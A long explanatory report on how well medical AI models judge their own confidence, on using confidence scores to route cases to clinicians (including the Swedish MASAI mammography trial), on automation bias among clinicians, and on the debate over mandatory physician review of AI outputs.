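GPT-5 had the best calibration on the intact questions, but it abstained only half as often as GPT-4o, and its expected calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.60 on the altered questions. Good calibration on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration when the questions change in a way the test did not cover.

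However, GPT-5's stated confidence did provide a warning, since it fell by 12 percentage points and exceeded 80% for fewer than a quarter of the model's wrong choices, compared with about 70% of GPT-4o's. GPT-5 therefore looks safer than GPT-4o on stated confidence, although counting abstentions favors GPT-4o.

The wording of the new option may have caused some of the failures. The questions still contained all the clinical information and lacked only the correct option, so "insufficient information" was often literally false. "None of these" would have been true. A model or a student might reasonably pick the closest remaining option instead. The experiment also had no doctors for comparison.

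Other research makes it unlikely that the wording explains everything. According to *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026), Griot and colleagues had already found similar failures with MetaMedQA, a test they published in 2025. Models that did well on ordinary medical questions often failed to recognise that the right answer was missing or that a question had no answer. Griot and colleagues concluded that the models lacked essential metacognition, the ability to judge their own thinking.

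*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) ran the same test on two OpenAI models, the small GPT-4.1-nano and the much stronger GPT-5.5.

| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Recognised that the right answer was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Recognised that the question had no answer | 25.9% | 56.2% |

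GPT-5.5 was much better on every measure, which counts against the idea that language models lack this ability. But it still failed to detect almost a third of the missing answers and more than two-fifths of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence was high even when it was wrong.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that giving models an explicit option to abstain made medical answers safer, while larger models and more elaborate prompts made little difference. Tahermazandarani's models had that option but still used it less than 40% of the time.

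### Weak spots behind a good average

Nazzal's own experiment shows how an average can hide a serious problem. He wrote 45 short cases in which the patient's memory trouble came from either probable Alzheimer's disease or depression, varied the strength of the evidence, and gave each case to GPT-4.1-nano with three different prompts. On the cases with a right answer, the model was right 93.5% of the time but its average confidence was 78.4%, so it was underconfident on average.

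All seven of the model's errors came from moderately strong cases of Alzheimer's disease in which some of the evidence was conflicting or missing. When the evidence conflicted, the model was right on only four of nine attempts, though its confidence averaged 73%. It tended to choose depression instead, which could delay a dementia diagnosis. The nine attempts involved only three cases, so the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy is very uncertain, but the overall figures alone would not have shown it.

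Boie and colleagues looked for weak spots by specialty. They gave six models 100 questions from each of 20 medical fields.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

Gemini was the second most accurate model but had the second-worst calibration. Differences between specialties were larger than most differences between models. The average expected calibration error ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

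The models were also least accurate in social and preventive medicine. If a model gives roughly the same high confidence in every field, its calibration will look worst where its accuracy is lowest, so low accuracy alone could explain the finding. The researchers did not control for difficulty. Whatever the cause, a hospital that fitted one correction to all specialties together would leave the model overconfident in some and underconfident in others.

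A model can also be confident in an answer when part of its reasoning is unsound. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that when models on the Spanish examination chose the right answer but rejected another option for an unsound reason, their confidence was no lower than when their reasoning was sound.

### Newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-5 are no longer current, and later models are considerably better at medical questions. The most informative test of the later models' confidence is RadLE 2.0, from a laboratory at Ashoka University in India, described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The laboratory tested 16 models and a panel of radiologists on 200 radiology cases. For each case, a model could give an answer with a confidence from 0 to 4, or say "I don't know" and score zero. A high-confidence answer earned full points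 if it was right and lost the same number if it was wrong.

The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model, almost equal to the radiologists', but it must have scored at least 230 points below them. Most of that gap presumably came from confident mistakes. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to hand over to a radiologist. Open models and models with special medical training answered nearly every case and were often wrong.

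The scoring may be flawed. If lower confidence reduces the gain and the loss by the same proportion, anyone who is more than 50% sure does best by claiming full confidence, a problem the Brier score avoids. The total scores of both the models and the radiologists may therefore reflect how they responded to the rules as well as how well they judged their answers.

*MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, an evaluation by the company Cortico, scored 20 models, including still newer ones, on 900 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 73.5 points, but the test could not reliably separate it from the next four, which included GPT-6 Astra with 68.8. The small, older Llama 3.1 8B scored −116.6, worse than if it had escalated every patient. The score measures what models decide to do, so it gives only indirect evidence about their calibration.

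### Models and doctors compared

Models, like doctors, can remain far too confident when their accuracy drops. Internists were only slightly less confident on hard cases, though they got nearly all of them wrong. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the right option, GPT-5's share of right choices fell from 83% to 19%, but its confidence fell only from 81% to 69%. Irrelevant details can also mislead both models and clinicians. According to ICT&Health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* (2025), the neurology resident Liam McCoy found that leading models gave too much weight to trivial details and failed to change their conclusions when information about the patient changed.

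The difference between self-assessment and self-monitoring has a rough parallel in AI models. Eva and Regehr found that people's hesitation over a question predicted their errors better than their overall opinion of themselves did. Similarly, a model's token probabilities predict its errors better than the confidence it states. In both cases, researchers learned more from a by-product of answering than from asking for an opinion. The parallel is imperfect because a model's stated confidence refers to a particular question, not to its overall ability.

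The faculty doctors' AUROC of about 0.64 in Friedman's study is not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 0.82. The doctors faced deliberately difficult cases and gave only a yes-or-no sign of confidence, whether they would seek help. The model answered examination questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The fairer comparison is RadLE 2.0, where radiologists did better than the models on the same cases.

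The doctors in Friedman's study were more often underconfident than overconfident, while the models in these studies were mostly overconfident. Doctors may still hide their doubts to protect their standing with colleagues. Training that rewards guessing and confident answers can have a similar effect on models.

A model's overconfidence is easier to correct than a doctor's, at least on average. A developer can fit a reliable temperature to a model's confidence in minutes, but no doctor sees enough patients with confirmed diagnoses for anyone to do the same for her. The correction holds only while new cases resemble the old ones, and the developer has to repeat it when the model changes. Mistakes that remain after the correction also spread further than a doctor's. If one doctor tends to mistake early Alzheimer's disease for depression, a colleague giving a second opinion may well catch it,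 but a second copy of the same model will probably make the same mistake.

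## Using a model's confidence to decide which cases a clinician reviews, from 2023 to now

If a clinician has to check every answer an AI system gives, the system saves little work. Confidence routing is a compromise in which the hospital sets a confidence threshold, accepts the model's answers that meet it, and sends the remaining cases to a clinician.

Two numbers describe how well this works. Coverage is the share of cases in which the hospital accepts the model's answer without review. The other number is the error rate among those accepted cases. For $n$ cases and a threshold $\tau$,

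$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cases with confidence} \ge \tau}{n} \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers with confidence} \ge \tau}{\text{cases with confidence} \ge \tau}$$

If a model's confidence scores track its accuracy, raising the confidence threshold makes its recommendations more reliable but means fewer patients receive one. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) found this pattern.

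### The errors nobody sees

Suppose a model reads 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. The hospital refers the 2,000 cases where the model is least confident to clinicians, leaving 80% to the model alone (its coverage). The referred cases contain 300 of the errors, whereas 2,000 cases picked at random would contain only about 100, so the confidence scores are useful. But the other 200 errors are among the 8,000 cases that no clinician reviews, an error rate of 2.5%. Clinicians may also miss some of the 300 errors referred to them. A second reader or more time per case could help with those, but wouldn't find any of the other 200.

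The hospital could raise the threshold to refer another 2,000 cases. If those cases contain 120 errors, coverage drops to 60% and the error rate among accepted cases drops to 1.3%. The clinicians' workload doubles, but the additional cases contain less than half as many errors as the original 2,000.

It could also check a random sample of the accepted cases. At an error rate of 2.5%, the chance that a sample of 120 contains at least one error is

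$$1 - 0.975^{120} \approx 0.95$$

so a hospital that checks 120 cases and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that the rate is below 2.5%. To be equally confident that it is below 0.5%, the hospital would need about 600 cases without an error. Such a sample shows how well the routing works but does little for the patients affected, since 120 cases will contain only about three of the 200 errors.

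### Comparing the model with the clinician

With a fixed threshold, a case may go to a clinician who will do worse than the model. In July 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) announced CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), which takes this into account. It uses old cases with known AI scores, clinicians' decisions and true diagnoses to learn at which scores the AI is more likely to be right than the clinicians. If the AI is right in 90% of cases at a certain score and clinicians are right in 85% of the same cases, referring them to clinicians would add errors.

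On a large set of stored British mammograms, CoDoC would have produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual system of two readers and an arbitrator, while missing cancers at the same rate and cutting the clinicians' workload by 66%. Google DeepMind described the settings as hypothetical. Radiologists might read differently if they knew they were seeing only the cases an AI had referred to them.

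### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for routing comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial of routine breast screening in southwest Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI support.

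In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. A low score amounts to confidence that there is no cancer, so this was a form of confidence routing. It was milder than the example above because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The radiologists could see the score and, on mammograms that scored 8 or more, marks on the suspicious areas.

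*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the detection and workload results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) added the results on interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

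| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are a good external standard because they come to light whatever the radiologists thought of the mammogram. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a rate ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit of the interval, an 18% increase, is just below that margin.

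Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but the evidence is weaker than that. A difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so extra detections raise it even if no interval cancer is prevented. Some of the extra cancers may never have harmed the women who had them. Radiologists in the AI group found 68 cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, against 45 in the other group, though none of the increase was in the lowest grade.

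*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's earlier safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, shows how well the score sorted the mammograms of the first 39,996 women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

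If nobody had read the mammograms that scored below 10, screening would have missed at least 36 of the 244 cancers. Leaving only those that scored 1 to 7 unread would have missed at least six, or about one for every 5,000 mammograms. There may have been more cancers in that group, because only one radiologist read each mammogram, knowing the score was low. The score was also much better at picking out cancers that radiologists saw than those they missed. Lång and colleagues cite studies of old mammograms in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10 on the same version of Transpara, compared with only 45% of interval cancers.

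A Norwegian study used 30,724 stored three-dimensional mammograms to test sending only the high-risk scans to a radiologist. According to *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026), this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. A weakness of the 2.7% figure is that it leaves out cancers that the original readers missed.

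### Why it worked in Sweden

Transpara only assesses mammograms for signs of cancer. Its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, with more than 10,000 cancers marked using biopsy results, including some that radiologists had overlooked on earlier mammograms. Before the trial began, researchers had also compared its scores with later diagnoses, so they knew roughly how many cancers to expect at each score.

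The radiologists also kept every decision about whom to recall. Their instructions were to recall women whose mammograms were in the riskiest 1% or so, except for obvious false alarms, yet they recalled only 39% of these women. If they had recalled all of them, the AI group would probably have had many more false positives.

It is unclear how much the routing itself contributed to the extra detections. A second reader normally finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, according to a meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite, so cutting the number of readings should have slightly lowered detection. The AI's marks on suspicious areas, and knowing which mammograms were high-risk, probably account for the increase. The trial is therefore good evidence that a hospital can safely use a well-tested score to reduce the number of second readings when radiologists also have the AI's help, but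 it did not test leaving confident cases unread.

All the readings took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. National programmes elsewhere have had similar results, though not in randomised trials. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens in Denmark while the reading workload fell by a third. A much larger trial, due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, has just begun in England, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

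### Routing by a language model's stated confidence

Language models answer far more varied questions than Transpara, and a chatbot's most readily available score is the confidence it states. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that stated confidence is good enough to decide which cases a clinician reviews. Eight open models that can process images classified single slices from brain MRI scans by whether they showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 for each slice. The main test used 1,206 slices from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 70% of the slices were abnormal.

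The researchers tried every possible threshold for each of the eight models. They chose and tested the thresholds on the same cases, which should overstate the models' performance, but no threshold kept the error rate among accepted answers to 5% or less. With a limit of 10%, Google's Gemma-4-12B could have decided 24% of the slices, and no other model could have decided more than 2.5%.

The main problem was that confidence depended more on which answer a model gave than on whether the answer was right. Gemma's confidence averaged 97% for "abnormal" answers and about 91% for "normal" ones, whether or not they were correct. A threshold between those averages mostly separates "abnormal" answers from "normal" ones, which can be done without a confidence score. With an error rate of up to 20% allowed, accepting every "abnormal" answer from Gemma covered 52% of the slices, while the best confidence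 threshold covered 48%.

Some of the models' errors may have been reasonable answers. The correct labels came from outlines that annotators had drawn using several types of scan, so an abnormality may have been invisible on the one slice a model saw. But when the researchers retested four models on only large abnormalities and normal slices well away from any outline, still no threshold met the 5% target. The models were also fairly small, and Sabbaghziarani and colleagues point to other studies in which token probabilities or separately trained estimators supported safer routing.

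Some systems refer cases for reasons besides low confidence. The one in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) also does so when the symptoms in the notes don't support the diagnosis or when the language of the notes makes a misreading likely. These extra rules can catch mistakes made with high confidence, which a confidence threshold alone can't. *ConfTriage* (2026) sends uncertain cases of lung nodules to a specialist AI model instead of a person, but says that any clinical use must include a way to pass cases to a human reader. Referral to a person doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. *OmniMed-Jev* cites a study in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses than clinicians working without a model.

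### When patients, equipment or information change

A threshold that works in one clinic can fail in another, even if the model reads scans equally well in both. Gemma recognised 61.6% of the abnormal slices and wrongly flagged 29.8% of the normal ones. If 700 of 1,000 slices are abnormal, it would flag 431 abnormal slices and 89 normal ones, so 17% of its "abnormal" answers would be wrong. If only 100 are abnormal, it would flag 62 abnormal slices and 268 normal ones, and 81% of those answers would be wrong. Gemma is also most confident in its "abnormal" answers. A hospital that set its threshold in a brain tumour clinic and then used it for patients with ordinary headaches would probably accept mostly false alarms.

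Testing on healthy people can also make a poor model look safe. The researchers showed the same models 2,682 slices from healthy volunteers. InternVL2.5-8B was wrong on only 4% of them, so it would have met the 5% target without referring anyone. But it missed 58% of the abnormal slices from the glioma patients.

New equipment can have a similar effect. Lång and colleagues expect an AI system's performance to vary with image processing and software updates, and say hospitals would need to monitor it. Even in MASAI, the system was set to give about a tenth of mammograms a score of 10, but only 7.2% got one. This did little harm because radiologists read the rest anyway. If a hospital left low-scoring mammograms unread and a new machine lowered the scores, some cancers would move into the unread group. Staff could notice such a shift without waiting for any diagnosis by tracking the share of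 cases above the threshold. But a steady share doesn't prove that the score still separates sick patients from healthy ones, so they would also need to check a random sample of accepted cases.

Missing information is harder to deal with because the best response is often to find out more, which simple routing doesn't allow. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three models that could diagnose a patient, ask for one more piece of information, or hand the case to a clinician. The models saw 50 synthetic patients, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available information, making 200 cases, and were not told how much was missing. In about two-thirds of the cases, the three models did not all choose the same action. When nothing was missing, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information in half of the cases, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 2%.

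Yang and Wu also ran Qwen on the same cases with only two options, to diagnose or abstain. It made 137 diagnoses, 32 of them wrong, compared with 108, 30 of them wrong, when it could also ask. With the option to ask, the error rate among the cases it decided rose from 23% to 28%. Wrong diagnoses fell by seven among the complete cases but rose by five among the incomplete ones, where asking should have helped most. The numbers are small, the patients were invented, and Yang and Wu made this comparison only for Qwen. Still, the results give no reason to assume that a model will detect when it has too little information.

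A hospital can avoid depending on that ability. In MASAI, Transpara failed to score 306 of the first 39,996 mammograms in its group, and these automatically went to standard double reading. A language model given an incomplete record will usually still produce an answer and a confidence score, so the hospital would need a separate check, such as requiring certain test results to be in the record before it accepts any answer without review.

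## Whether clinicians catch the AI's mistakes, from 2023 to now

Confidence routing helps patients only if the clinicians who receive the doubtful cases notice when the AI is wrong. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all go further, recommending that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The paper describes this safeguard as flawed because it assumes that clinicians with little spare time or attention can look after patients and also reliably correct a complex system.

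In their example, an endocrinologist scans a patient's thyroid and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the AI's opinion, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to justify her decision and may be liable for the delay if the AI was right. To choose well, she must judge how likely she is to be right about this nodule and whether the AI is more likely to be right. Overruling the AI therefore depends on self-assessment, and doctors' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy on hard cases.

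### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it in 27 radiologists, who each rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

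| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Each gap also partly reflects the help that right suggestions gave, since the comparison does not include readings without any suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a real tool that was wrong 30% of the time, so they may be even less suspicious of a more accurate one.

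*Automation bias in action*, a British experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues published in July 2026, tested how a real commercial AI system affected ten readers from the national screening programme. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with the AI marking suspicious areas and scoring each one. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

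Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less closely at these cancers when they had the AI, with about 6% fewer fixations per second. This change is small compared with the loss of sensitivity, so the readers probably looked at many of the cancers they missed and took the absence of an AI mark as reassurance.

False alarms did less damage. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The AI's scores may explain the improvement. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did after seeing that the AI's highest score for any area was 35%. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms had no effect on very experienced readers, who called 63% of the affected brain scans unremarkable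 with or without AI. Among inexperienced readers, the share fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it. The study had only nine readers.

A false alarm marks a place that an experienced reader can check, but when the AI misses a cancer, she has to search the whole image for something the AI's result implies is not there. This matters for any system that sends its confident negative results to a single reader for a quick look, as the Swedish screening trial did. The British researchers recommend setting AI tools to miss as few cancers as possible, since readers can dismiss false alarms. But they also advise against adding more marks, because readers took a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none. Making a given system more sensitive usually increases the number of marks.

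### Explanations of a biased model

Regulators hoped that clinicians would spot an AI's mistakes if they could see the reasons for its output. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician reviewed written cases and chest X-rays of patients whose lungs were failing, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They diagnosed two cases unaided, three with a reasonably accurate AI model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

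Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps highlighting the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. For the model biased by age, the highlighted areas included the patient's bones, whose density changes with age but does not indicate whether they have pneumonia (University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. Heatmaps reduced the loss by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made no difference. To spot a biased model from a heatmap, a clinician has to understand what the heatmap shows and why that is a bad sign, and few have had reason to learn this.

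Biased predictions lowered accuracy about four times as much as standard predictions raised it. As a rough estimate, a model would therefore do more harm than good if more than about one in five of a hospital's patients got a biased prediction.

### Advice in fluent language

Language models present wrong answers in confident, well-organised prose. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

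Assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which doctors had seen the errors. Doctors with the original advice averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed set still had sound advice for half of its cases, so the loss on the three altered cases was probably larger, up to about 28 points if scores on the other cases were unaffected. The trial had no group without AI and no group without the course, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none or whether the course helped. However, the course clearly did not fully protect these doctors from the errors.

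*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) investigated why users are so easily persuaded by comparing people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, and how well each separated right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hospitals could ask developers to do the same, although it helps only where internal confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

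### Drafted replies to patients

Many doctors now have language models draft replies to patients' questions. A study by Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, found that 7% of AI-generated replies would be unsafe if the doctor sent them unedited. At that rate, 70 of every 1,000 drafts would be unsafe, and if doctors corrected nine out of ten of those, seven unsafe messages would still reach patients.

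In practice, doctors seem to rewrite most drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital who sent 919 messages. They started from the draft in 58% of cases, but fewer than half of those replies kept more than a tenth of the suggested text, or only about a quarter of all messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in hospital pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them.

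This eases the worry that doctors approve drafts carelessly, but it undermines the main reason for using drafts, which is to save time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, which concluded that doctors may spend more time editing a draft than they would writing the reply themselves. A hospital that introduced drafts to save time may then press its doctors to edit less. Heavy editing also doesn't prove that doctors catch the dangerous errors, since they may be changing the tone and leaving a wrong dose uncorrected.

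### Skill without the AI

A clinician can check an AI only while she can still do the task herself. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (HMP Global Learning Network). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

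The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers told The Hospitalist that a fall in detection rates of this size, in several centres and among most of the doctors, pointed to a real change in behaviour. But the study used past records of different patients from different periods, so other changes at the centres, such as in workload or the mix of patients, could have contributed. The researchers were surprised that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, but regression to the mean would produce that pattern with or without AI.

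Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors used to having the AI mark polyps might search less thoroughly without it but still be able to find them when they try. Reminders could fix that, whereas lost skill would require retraining. Either explanation should concern a hospital that relies on these doctors to catch the AI's mistakes.

AI may also help doctors learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned colonoscopy with AI did better in later independent work than those trained conventionally. That study was also retrospective and covered only six doctors.

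### Should a doctor have to approve every decision?

Most medical organisations think doctors should stay involved when AI is used. In August 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework that keeps doctors central to care, and its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop". Under the framework, doctors are responsible for weighing the evidence against each patient's circumstances and goals. On this view, a test result is only one part of a medical decision, and someone must be accountable for the whole decision.

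The same week, JAMA published the opposite argument, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They think AI alone is likely to do better than doctors, with or without AI, at five tasks, including diagnosis and managing chronic disease. Once it does, they argue, a doctor who reviews its work will tend to make the results worse.

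A little arithmetic shows why this could happen. Let $e$ be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, $s$ the share of those errors that the doctor corrects, and $f$ the share of right answers that she mistakenly changes. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

$$s\,e > f\,(1-e), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{s}{f} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

A doctor who corrects half of an AI's errors but changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones would improve the results if the AI were wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000, because she would fix 50 and spoil 18. If the AI were wrong in only ten, she would fix five and spoil about 20. To fix more answers than she spoiled at that error rate, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

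Automation bias lowers $s$. Emanuel and his co-authors put more weight on the opposite fault, distrust of algorithms, which raises $f$. About three-quarters of studies on the subject found that people override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and the tendency is strongest among experts (Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026)).

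Their main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Where humans were better than the AI, combining the two improved results, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. This suggests that doctors add nothing to the AI's performance, which is a weaker claim than that they make it worse.

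epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) singles out another comparison, in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning and doctors using GPT-4 had 76%. It comes from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial of whether access to the model helped doctors more than their usual resources did. Doctors who consult a chatbot while they work are not in the same position as doctors who must approve its finished answer, so the trial is only indirect evidence about mandatory review.

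Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases and simulated patients. They also make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. They dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 used older versions of ChatGPT, but much of their own evidence also comes from older models. Newer models would probably strengthen their case on written diagnosis. Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual clinic that uses AI, and his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

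The cardiologist Eric Topol replied that AI's superiority "remains unproven" because the studies were not done in real-world medicine (Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*). Sumant Ranji, a hospital doctor, argued in an online post that doing better on a measurable task doesn't always make patients healthier. He cited a trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI adviser improved doctors' notes but did not reduce treatment failures. The AI in that trial assisted clinicians, so the result supports the American Medical Association's position no more than it supports Emanuel's.

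The oncologist Vinay Prasad thought it entirely plausible that doctors would override a better AI and harm patients, but he saw little use in arguing about forecasts. A reader commenting on his essay raised a stronger objection. In a simulated case, an expert has already checked that the information is complete and true, so the doctor has nothing to correct. But real records contain old mistakes, and the doctor may be the only one who can ask the patient about them. If the reader is right, the experiments understate $s$ because they leave out the errors doctors are best placed to catch.

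Counting errors also gives each one equal weight. A doctor who prevents one death but orders four unnecessary blood tests has still helped, even though she introduced more errors than she fixed. The case for a responsible human also rests partly on accountability, since patients may want someone who can explain a decision and answer for it, though a signature alone provides little of that. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that mandatory review moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who did not build the system and often can't see how it works.

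Both camps could accept a rule that varies by task. A hospital would measure $s$, $f$ and $e$ for each use of AI and keep mandatory review where it reduces harm. Hardly any of these experiments measured all three with real patients.

### Making the check work better

One way to limit automation bias is to have clinicians record their own opinion before they see the AI's result. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), the AI replaced the second of two human readers, and further readers arbitrated when needed. On stored mammograms from 50,000 British women, this arrangement was no worse than two human readers, within a margin of 5%, at finding cancers and clearing healthy women. The AI's result can't influence a first reader who never sees it, but it can still influence whoever arbitrates.

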